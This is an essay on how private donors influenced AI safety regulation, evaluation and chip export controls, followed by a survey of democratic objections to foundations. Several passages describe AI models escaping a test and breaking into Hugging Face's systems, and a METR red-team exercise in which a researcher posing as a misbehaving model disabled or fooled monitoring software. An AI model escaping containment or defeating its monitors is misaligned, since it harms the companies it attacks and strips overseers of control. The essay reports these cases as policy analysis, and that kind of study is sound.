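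Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, partly because it applied to models based on their size and cost instead of how people would use them. He asked a group of experts for advice, and their final report in June 2025 emphasised transparency. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, then added the experts' findings to a milder one, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

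SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes the legislature's reasons, which were that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks, but not all of them reported enough. This is unusually good evidence of how the idea reached public policy. Policies that companies had adopted by choice became compulsory about two years after METR's team proposed them.

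The legislature had no evidence that these policies prevent accidents. Two years of practice had shown only that companies could write them without much difficulty. The law also lets each company choose its own tests and thresholds, so a company with a weak policy can still comply.

Officials refused some of what the safety groups wanted. SB 1047 would have required outside audits, whereas SB 53 requires developers only to describe how they use outside assessors. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, after OpenAI's own models had hacked another company (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

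New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Donor-funded groups had campaigned for such laws in several states, but a state can also copy California without help from donors.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. A code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Under the code, developers should write a safety framework that defines levels of risk in advance and, in many cases, use independent evaluators.

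Independent experts led the drafting of the code, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. One of the vice-chairs was Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research centre that Open Philanthropy had funded for years. His role shows that he influenced the code as a whole, but it would be hard to credit GovAI with any particular clause. The drafters revised the text several times after companies, governments and campaigners objected.

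Companies can also refuse to sign the code and show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to see a model only shortly before its release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked two outside groups to investigate, one of which was Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

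In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Later that month both companies and four others signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

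Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes earlier terms under which the company could have blocked a METR review entirely, though it made no redactions to that one.

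METR published its first findings under the new arrangement on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Publishing this disagreement suggests that METR has some independence.

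Readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused to hand over the full report because it could help other AI developers. She accepted that this makes METR's work hard to check. A private evaluator can therefore see evidence that is withheld from an elected committee. SB 53 also allows redactions, but it requires companies to keep what they redact for five years, so state officials could at least ask for it later.

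OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. Researchers complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that few could talk freely to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Apollo secured the right to publicly disclose the limits on its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

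In December 2026 the White House published deadlines for the commitments in the accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each due to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

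Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison between METR and bank supervisors because METR has too few staff, some of them have close friends at AI companies, and Anthropic can end their access whenever it likes. METR acknowledges the social ties. The lack of legal power seems the most serious of these problems. Unlike a bank, which cannot turn its supervisors away, an AI company would still decide what evaluators saw even if a government gave them more staff and stricter conflict-of-interest rules.

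Companies are following donors into funding AI evaluation faster than governments are. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, or about $200 million a year each, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). By comparison, METR was seeking about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in late 2025. METR takes no money from AI companies, though it does use free access to their models. Anthropic will pay Accenture but has said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026).

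After the Hugging Face attack, companies would have faced calls for outside scrutiny even if METR and Apollo had not existed, and they could have hired consultants instead. Because of earlier grants, some experienced evaluators were available within weeks, and at least one of them did not depend on AI companies for its income.

### Research on chips

Export controls on chips are the clearest example of a government decision that followed donor-funded analysis. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which began with a 2019 grant from Open Philanthropy, mapped which companies and countries made each part of an advanced chip. They found that China could not make the best chips without machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.

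In 2020 two CSET researchers, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, published a paper through the Brookings Institution on keeping China dependent on democracies for advanced chips. They wanted to restrict exports of the machines that make chips, partly so that China would have to keep buying chips from democracies. Khan then joined the National Security Council. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of the machines and the most powerful AI chips.

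The government used CSET's research but went further than the 2020 paper. It might well have acted without the grant. The first Trump administration had already pressed the Dutch to block sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and a national commission recommended tighter controls on such equipment in 2021. CSET probably made the rules more precise and may have led the government to adopt them sooner.

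In policy R&D, a pilot is supposed to find loopholes before a policy becomes law. The US government could not try its chip export controls on only some of China's buyers first, so the first real test came after it had acted. The rule covered powerful chips that could exchange data with one another above a set speed. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering China a version that exchanged data below that speed. The Commerce Department closed the loophole in October 2023.

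Donors continue to commission this sort of analysis. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, for work on how countries such as Britain, Japan and Canada can help make AI safer. The foundation starts from the view that AI is more likely to be safe if more democratic countries shape it. Researchers could test that view and find it wrong, but they might reasonably doubt that the foundation would fund such work.

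### Rules triggered by computing power

A law on dangerous AI models has to define which models it covers, preferably before anyone has built them. Many proposals use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train the model. For language models, a common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, needs about 10^26 operations. A developer can work this out before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists.

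In July 2023 GovAI's Anderljung and many co-authors, including staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper gave 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold for regulation. Three months later President Biden issued an executive order that required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than that number of operations. Officials may not have got the figure from GovAI, since AI companies were also talking to the White House directly that summer.

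| Rule | Training operations | What it requires | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | 10^26 | Reports to the government | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Risk assessment and incident reports | Has applied since August 2025 |
| SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26, and a cost above $100 million | Audits and a means of shutdown | Newsom vetoed it |
| US "AI diffusion" export rule, January 2025 | 10^26 | A licence to export some models | The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025 |
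| SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | Safety frameworks and reports | In force since January 2026 |

Biden's order lasted less than 15 months. The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but never finished them, and no released model was publicly known to have passed the 10^26 threshold before Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. That left little evidence of whether the threshold worked, though California later used the same number.

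SB 53 requires a transparency report only for models that used more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that now looks too high. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, fell below it. Some of the most capable models in the world may therefore not need a report. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but another company might not.

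backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that the disclosure also undermines proposals for international agreements that would monitor large computing centres. If dangerous models need less computing power than expected, more people can build them unnoticed. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may still be above 10^26.

A bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress would set a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. The investor David Sacks objected that this would eventually cover much smaller companies, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Any fixed threshold goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling roughly threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train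 today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years, which is below both thresholds.

The researchers who promoted thresholds anticipated much of this. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of GovAI argued in 2024 that computing power should be used only as a first filter to decide which models need closer testing. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definition. This review may be the most useful part of the rule because it lets officials correct a number that nobody could test in advance.

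### People who moved into government

Much of this analysis reached officials because the researchers who produced it joined the government. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, joined the White House in 2021 to work on technology and national security. His CSET colleague Tarun Chhabra took a senior post at the National Security Council. Ben Buchanan, another CSET researcher, later became the White House's special adviser on AI. Several of the people who helped write the government's chip controls had recently studied chips with a donor's funding.

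Matheny left in 2022 to run RAND, the research institute where Nelson and Arrow had once worked. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023, much of it for work on AI. That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft Biden's executive order, and RAND confirmed it. RAND's participation is therefore documented, but it is weaker evidence of what the money changed, because security officials had asked RAND for analysis and presumably already wanted to act on AI.

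Other grants pay for people earlier in their careers. The Horizon Institute for Public Service recruits AI and biosecurity specialists and pays them while they work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. By October 2023 Horizon fellows were working in the defence, homeland security and state departments and for two congressional committees that deal with technology.

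A fellow's influence is harder to trace than a report's. A fellow working as a congressional aide might persuade a senator to drop a bad clause, and no document would record it. Fellowship programmes can list where their fellows went, but the list does not show what those offices would have done with a different aide or with none. If more offices want fellows than a programme can supply, it could choose among them by lottery, though no one seems to have tried this. Researchers could then compare offices with and without fellows by how many AI bills they introduced or how often they questioned agencies about AI.

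Grants for training people put experts in the right jobs, but this gave their policies little protection from an election. An elected official can ignore a fellow's advice, and a new administration can replace senior appointees. In April 2024 Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center, became head of AI safety at the American AI safety institute. Within a year a new administration had revoked the order that led to the institute, and it soon removed "safety" from the institute's name.

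When a department hires a former fellow permanently, public money pays the salary. Without the grants, Congress and the agencies would still have hired people to work on AI after ChatGPT's release, but probably later, and those hires would probably have had less technical knowledge. Young researchers would also have found it harder to leave much better-paid jobs at AI companies.

### Rules that cannot be piloted

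A trial like the one on court reminders would not work for a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose each American state has a 1% chance of an AI disaster every year, and a new law would cut that chance to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance, researchers would need about 4,700 years of observations with the law and as many without it. If 25 states adopted the law and 25 did not, the trial would last nearly 190 years.

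Even then the comparison would be unfair, because a California law changes how companies train models that people use in every other state, and a disaster that began in one state could spread to all of them.

Donor-funded researchers can test some of the safeguards at AI companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic and played the part of a misbehaving AI model. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the software meant to catch such behaviour. But the software would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also had access to the researcher's notes, as it can have access to a model's reasoning. METR concluded that the models of the time would have had great difficulty defeating these monitors. The experiment could have shown that the safeguard worked or that it failed, and the company could fix the flaws it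 found.

Governments could ask for more tests of this kind. A company could plant a known flaw in a model and see how many evaluators find it, or two teams could assess the same model separately to see whether they agree. Either test would take only months. Neither could show that a safeguard that works in tests will also stop a more capable model, where it may be needed most.

Regulators can learn from near misses, as they do in aviation, where near misses are far more common than crashes. California's SB 53 requires developers to report few of them. A developer must report losing control of a model if someone dies or is injured. If nobody is hurt, it usually has to report the incident only if the model deceived it in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A state that wanted to learn from near misses before a serious accident would require many more reports.

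The idea of a hand-over from foundations to government also fits regulation poorly. A county that adopts a preschool programme starts paying the teachers, but when California began requiring safety frameworks, the companies kept paying for most of the work and the state gained only the authority to demand it. Whether officials have enough expertise to tell a good safety framework from a bad one is therefore a better measure of a rule's success than public spending.

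Officials can't test such rules by experiment, so they have to judge them by estimating the risk. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, a law that cut the yearly chance of one by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth about $1 billion a year. A law that cut it by only a thousandth of a point would be worth $10 million a year, which might not cover the cost of complying. Many of the people qualified to make these estimates work for AI companies or for groups that depend on the same few donors, so a government that wants an independent estimate will have to pay for its own experts.

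## Whether private donors should have this influence

Nobody elected the donors whose grants helped shape California's AI safety law and America's chip controls. In his discovery argument, Rob Reich treats this independence from voters as useful. Since before the Rockefeller Foundation opened, critics have seen it as the main problem with foundations.

### Rockefeller's charter

In March 1910 the Senate received a bill to give John D. Rockefeller's planned foundation a federal charter. Opponents feared that his money would give him influence over public problems without public oversight. According to the Rockefeller Foundation, this opposition forced it to incorporate in New York State instead, in 1913.

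The next spring, National Guard troops and company guards attacked a camp of striking coal miners at Ludlow, Colorado. About 20 people died, including 11 children. The Rockefellers controlled the largest coal company in the dispute, and their foundation soon hired Mackenzie King, a former Canadian labour minister, to study industrial relations. Frank Walsh, who chaired the federal Commission on Industrial Relations, believed that a business was using a charity to shape opinion about its own strike. Cuban's *Philanthropic Advocacy for School Reforms* quotes Walsh's view that foundations "appear to be a menace to the welfare of society".

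Walsh's commission opened hearings on foundations in January 1915. *Would Hit the Size of Foundations*, a newspaper report of the first day, describes the testimony of Samuel Untermyer, a New York lawyer. He thought able people ran the foundations but wanted Congress to limit their size, stop them from accumulating income and replace retiring trustees with public ones.

John Haynes Holmes, a Unitarian minister, also accepted that Rockefeller's trustees were wise and well-meaning. He still found the foundation "repugnant to the whole idea of a democratic society", because a few people, however well they chose, would be deciding questions that belonged to everyone.

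The commission's staff report, which Walsh signed, estimated that the Rockefeller and Carnegie foundations had at least twice as much income as the federal government spent on education and social services. It also noted that they held shares in the big companies whose conduct they might study. It recommended federal charters, a cap on size and a ban on spending more than 10% of the endowment in a year. Congress adopted none of these proposals, and the payout rule it eventually wrote sets a minimum instead of a maximum.

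### Reich's three oddities

In a 2013 Boston Review essay, Reich identifies three features that make foundations odd institutions for a democracy. The first is that they are not accountable. Voters can remove an official and customers can leave a company, but neither could do anything about the $3.4 billion in grants that the Gates Foundation made in 2011. A foundation does not have to publish a strategy or evaluate its grants.

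The second is that donors can keep control forever. They may fill the board with relatives and friends, and their instructions can bind trustees after they die. When Reich wrote, the Gates Foundation's board consisted of Bill and Melinda Gates, Bill's father and Warren Buffett.

The third is public subsidy. Reich repeats a story about the financier George Soros, who supposedly ended an argument over grants by saying that it was his money. A junior employee, who did not keep the job for long afterward, replied that about half of it would otherwise have been in the Treasury.

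Larry Kramer replied in Boston Review that Reich's real concern was wealth. A rich individual can spend money on politics with fewer restrictions and less disclosure than a foundation, and also gets tax breaks, such as low rates on capital gains. The economist Christopher Coyne compared setting up a foundation to buying an expensive car. Reich answered that, by that logic, Coyne should want to abolish the tax deduction and charge sales tax on new foundations.

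Reich's answer deals with the subsidy, but Kramer's point about wealth still matters for reform, because a donor who dislikes new rules for foundations can give through a philanthropic LLC, which does not have to list its grants. Strict rules that apply only to foundations could therefore leave the public knowing less about who funds what.

### Unequal voice

*Philanthropy, the Nonprofit Sector & the Democratic Dilemma* (Hall, 2013) describes a conflict between "voice" and "equality". The American constitution lets people spend money on causes they believe in, while majority rule is supposed to give every citizen the same weight.

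Emma Saunders-Hastings argued in Boston Review that the tax break for foundations makes this conflict worse, because it signals to the public that finding new ideas is a job for the very rich. She also doubted that governments neglect rich people's opinions enough to need correcting. Some evidence suggests that those opinions differ from the general public's. Benjamin Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright surveyed 83 wealthy people in the Chicago area in 2011. Only 35% thought the federal government should spend whatever it takes to give every child a really good public school, compared with 87% of the general public. The sample was small, but large donors have had a lot of influence on schools.

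Paul Brest replied in Boston Review that foundations often oppose richer interests. His examples were campaigns against smoking, obesity and greenhouse gas emissions, in which the other side could afford far more advertising and lobbying. He admitted that conservative foundations had also paid think tanks to promote deregulation, which corporations were already promoting. He could think of no constitutional test that would allow the first kind of advocacy and forbid the second.

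Reich thought foundations were too small for their influence to be alarming. He called the Gates Foundation's $3 billion a year "puny" beside the more than $600 billion that American governments spent on schools. But school districts have committed nearly all their money to salaries, buildings and buses. If 1% were free for new ideas, that would be $6 billion, only twice the foundation's giving to all causes. A donor can have even more influence in a small field. Coefficient Giving expects to supply more than half of the main private funding for AI safety in 2026.

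### Whether private money displaces public money

Eric Beerbohm worried in Boston Review that a foundation might provide something that citizens should provide together. If it did so indefinitely, the government might never start providing it, or might stop.

The 1915 commission thought it had seen a similar effect on private giving. It complained in its report that Americans almost stopped organising relief for Belgium as soon as the Rockefeller Foundation announced that it would send some. Later researchers have mostly studied whether government spending displaces donations, which is the opposite of Beerbohm's worry. Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers combined the results of many such studies in 2017. In laboratory experiments, an extra dollar from the government reduced donations by 64 cents on average, but outside the laboratory donations rose by about six cents.

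Fewer studies examine whether governments cut back when donors give more. Garth Heutel tested this in 2014 using the tax returns of American nonprofits. His estimates suggested some crowding out, but were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Evidence from health aid is more worrying. Chunling Lu and colleagues estimated in 2010 that poor countries' governments cut their own health spending by between 43 cents and $1.14 for each dollar of health aid they received. They also estimated that governments spent more of their own money on health when the aid went to organisations outside government. The economist David Roodman later argued that the first estimate was fragile.

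A study in Uganda shows when displacement is most likely. Erika Deserranno, Aisha Nansamba and Nancy Qian (2020) followed villages where a charity began offering health services. If a village already had a government health worker, that worker often moved to the charity, people received less care overall and more infants died. In villages without one, the charity improved care and fewer infants died.

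By this logic, the early donors to AI safety research displaced very little government funding, because governments had hardly any programmes to cut. The risk is greater now, because Congress may see less need to pay for government evaluators if donors and companies are already paying for private ones. Britain, however, built a large public institute after donors had begun supporting the field.

Beerbohm also objects on principle that citizens may have no right to leave some decisions to a private body, even if the government would never have acted. Whether an AI model is too dangerous to release could well be such a decision. Donors can pay for the tests that inform it without making the decision themselves, as long as officials have the expertise and the legal power to disagree with the testers.

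### What grantees may give up

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin was more concerned about the organisations that take foundations' money. In Boston Review's *The Power and Influence of Grantors*, she warned that a foundation's lack of accountability could be "contagious". A university that needs grants may start choosing courses and professors to please a donor, although its faculty should judge them on academic grounds.

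In the early twentieth century, several American colleges gave up their religious affiliations so that their professors could qualify for pensions from a Carnegie foundation. The 1915 commission thought that a college willing to give up its religious affiliation for money would also give up almost anything it taught.

In a more recent case, a news agency published a series in October 2003 accusing the Ford Foundation of funding Palestinian groups that had behaved in antisemitic ways at a United Nations conference. Ford then restricted its grantees' political activities, according to The Nation's *Target Ford*. The Nation's *Taken for Granted* says most grantees were in no position to challenge the new terms. A handful did, including the American Civil Liberties Union, which turned down the money.

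In *Philanthropy, Public Funding, and the Future of Academic Freedom*, Dreiling and García-Caro (2025) describe a "channeling thesis", in which organisations adapt to what donors want in order to keep their funding, and over time fewer of them express serious dissent. This effect is hard to measure because a scientist who decides not to propose a project that donors might dislike leaves no record.

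Shiffrin also thought foundations could make debate more honest. If the Gates Foundation backed an alternative to the government's policy on testing teachers, and the government turned out to be right, the competition would make that easier to see. In practice, the foundation and the Obama administration were on the same side. She wanted governments to fund universities properly again, but public money can also come with political conditions, as it did for NIH grantees in 2025. Several funders who disagree with one another would protect researchers better than any single funder, public or private.

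### When the funders agree

Diane Ravitch once thought that foundations did what Reich describes. In *Funding Conventional Wisdom*, she wrote that they had tried out varied ideas for schools for many years, until the Gates, Broad and Walton foundations overshadowed the rest. She saw "no diversity, merely a consensus position". In *What Are Foundations For?*, Ravitch (2013) added that the three worked with the federal education department and excluded other views.

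Sarah Reckhow and Jeffrey Snyder measured how much major education foundations funded the same organisations. Cuban reports that in 2000, 23% of the education money they tracked went to organisations that at least two major foundations supported. By 2010 the share was 64%, and 13 of the 15 largest funders of schools had given to Teach for America, which places recent graduates in poor schools. The foundations may have chosen the same organisations because those were the best. But an idea that they all share gets little criticism from anyone they pay, and nearly all the states tried teacher scoring before its results were known.

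Many of the largest donors to AI safety come from effective altruism or have close ties to it. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant*, objects that Anthropic's listing has enriched many more people with the same outlook, who believe they know better than others where money should go. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that the movement gave Silicon Valley's elite a justification for hoarding wealth.

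But the donors' unusual outlook also explains why they funded AI safety when established foundations did not. They still disagree about important questions, such as whether to spend now or save for later. Other funders are entering the field. Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good* describes a joint fund, announced in 2025 by MacArthur, Ford and eight other foundations, that gave $500,000 each to nine organisations, including the AI Now Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Those grants total $4.5 million, while Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety in one month. If Coefficient and its allies have misjudged which dangers matter most, the other funders give too little to make up for it.

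### Donors with shares in AI companies

The 1915 commission suspected that foundations would be lenient with the companies they owned. Some donors who fund work on AI have a more direct conflict of the same kind, because they hold shares in the companies their grantees investigate.

The OpenAI Foundation has the largest conflict of interest. If a research finding lowered the value of its $167 billion stake in OpenAI by 1%, the foundation would lose about $1.7 billion, nearly as much as the main private funders together expect to spend on AI safety in 2026. When OpenAI reorganised in 2025, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, which the foundation appoints.

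The foundation's control of the company is also a safeguard. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, a committee of the foundation can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider its mission and not its shareholders' profits. If the foundation sold its shares and gave up control, its grants would raise fewer conflicts of interest, but it would lose a power that no other funder has. The foundation would do better to keep that power and let an independent body choose which researchers investigate OpenAI.

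Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient Giving with Cari Tuna, once attended Anthropic's board meetings as a non-voting observer. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that the couple moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit because they did not want to profit personally from selling it. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," Moskovitz said. He added that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

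Giving up billions of dollars is strong evidence that Moskovitz is not supporting AI safety to get richer. Some conflict remains, because the nonprofit will have less to give away if Anthropic's shares fall. The couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot check who runs it or whether it funds groups that assess Anthropic.

Personal ties can matter as much as owning shares. When Open Philanthropy promised $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, an OpenAI researcher who also advised Open Philanthropy. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky took a job there in 2025. The disclosure helped readers judge the grant, but it did not give them a second opinion from someone without such ties.

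### Paying for congressional staff and reporters

In *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, Tani (2025) recalls a 2023 Politico report that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and that it was paying for fellows who worked on AI for Democratic senators. Horizon says that its funders do not choose the fellows or decide where they work, and that the host offices supervise them.

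Outside groups have long paid for experts in Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science began a similar programme in 1973. Congress created some of the need for them when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. But a senator who cannot afford an AI specialist will probably take one paid for by somebody else, and one donor's recruits may share that donor's idea of which risks are serious. If Congress hired its own specialists again, offices could compare their advice with that of the fellows.

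Similar questions arise about the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for early-career reporters to work at news organisations such as Time and Bloomberg. In 2025 NBC News published a story about OpenAI's legal threats against nonprofits that had criticised it. OpenAI complained to NBC that the reporter was a Tarbell fellow and that the Future of Life Institute, one of those nonprofits, helped fund Tarbell. NBC then added a disclosure to the story.

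Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that the centre never directs coverage, and accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the reporting because it could not answer the facts. Coefficient, another of its funders, said it was not involved in coverage decisions. Tani thought the fellows had produced real scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic, but suggested that editors should think twice about accepting journalists from a group with an ideological point of view.

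The dispute over private donors' influence has grown as their funding has grown. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, accuses the company's allies of backing organisations that warn about AI. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reports that Tarbell promised in October 2026 to spend $10 million on AI coverage by the end of 2027.

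AI companies pay for journalism too. Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025) reports an agreement made that year, and Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) describes OpenAI's support for other local publishers. Tarbell's conflict is more direct, even if no donor ever reads a draft, because its fellows write about the subject their funders care about most, while a newsroom in Boulder will rarely investigate OpenAI. NBC could have dealt with much of that conflict by printing the disclosure before anyone complained.

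### The White House and effective altruism

In September 2026 donors' influence on AI became a political issue. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that senior figures in the Trump administration had begun attacking effective altruism. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes online messages that cast effective altruists as the enemy. According to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), the president's allies also tried to make Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the face of AI "doomerism".

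Olson reported that Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, circulated a 2010 blog post in which Amodei judged an adult's death "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death". Amodei was choosing between two health charities at the time, and Shultz notes that he later changed his mind. Critics of the campaign told Forlini that it was a distraction from growing public concern about AI (*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, 2026).

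Amodei's old views on charity are irrelevant to whether a donor-funded evaluator has tested a model correctly. The complaint that one movement supplies too much of the money is fairer, and people on the left make it too. By the end of the month, the administration had persuaded six companies to promise outside scrutiny of their models, which donor-funded groups had wanted for years.

These attacks may make donors more cautious. An essay on the National Education Policy Center's website says that after the Ford Foundation backed community control of schools in Brooklyn in the 1960s, Congress reacted with hostility and the large foundations went back to timid reforms. Tani reports that critical stories in Politico had already bothered Open Philanthropy, and that in 2025 it hired experienced political communications staff and changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Kramer was right that foundations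 answer to public opinion, but this kind of accountability discourages controversial grants whether or not they are good.

### What the remedies would cost

Most proposals for limiting donors' power would also make foundations less patient or less willing to take risks, some much more than others.

**Caps on size.** Pablo Eisenberg and Stanley Katz proposed capping foundations' assets at $5 billion or $15 billion, as Reich notes in Boston Review. At a 5% payout, a $15 billion foundation could still give $750 million a year, more than four times Coefficient's largest AI safety grant. A cap would therefore prevent little AI safety research, though it could rule out some very expensive work, such as eradicating a disease. The OpenAI Foundation would have to split into 12 parts, but this would not spread control more widely if the same people chose all 12 boards.

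A foundation that plans to close can still pay for very long studies, but a closing date concentrates the donor's influence into fewer years. At a 5% return, spending an endowment over 20 years instead of keeping it forever raises yearly grants by about 60%.

When ten foundations pool their money in one fund, no single foundation can dictate to a grantee, but unusual projects may be harder to fund. Suppose each foundation independently has a one-in-ten chance of liking a strange proposal. If the applicant can ask each foundation separately, the chance that at least one says yes is 65%. If a majority must agree, the chance of approval is about one in 7,000. Pooling is therefore better suited to work that needs protection from a single donor, such as testing AI models, than to speculative research.

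Since 2013 New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some grants by lottery among proposals that reviewers consider workable and potentially transformative. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany later tried something similar, so a private funder can do this without a new law. A lottery can help risky ideas get funded, and its rules can allow long grants. It would have suited Warren Weaver's programme at the Rockefeller Foundation poorly, because that programme depended on returning to the same scientists for decades. A citizens' jury could weigh competing aims, which a lottery cannot, but its members would stop serving long before a 20-year project ended.

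**Public matching.** Saunders-Hastings compares the present tax break to a matching grant for the rich, which the public could redirect. Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed a formula in 2018 that favours projects with many supporters. The total a project receives is

(√a + √b + √c + …)²

where a, b, c and so on are individual gifts. One person who gives $100 attracts no extra money, but 100 people who give $1 each bring the total to $10,000. Shiffrin suggested a milder version, in which private foundations would have to raise a small amount from the public to keep their tax advantages. Both favour causes that people already know about. AI safety research would have got very little in 2005, so public matching would probably do the most damage to long-range work.

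Disclosure and recusal rules would have the smallest drawbacks. Funders could publish their stakes in any company that their grantees assess, and board members with such stakes could leave decisions about those grants to others. Shiffrin would also keep donors off the boards of universities they support. Disclosure might deter a few donors to unpopular causes. Recusal is harder in AI safety because the field has few grantmakers, and many of them know people at AI companies.

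A funder could also pay an evaluator several years in advance, with no right to take the money back over its findings. That would protect the evaluator if the funder disliked the results and give it time for longer work. The funder would have to accept that some of the money will go to evaluators who turn out to be bad at the job.
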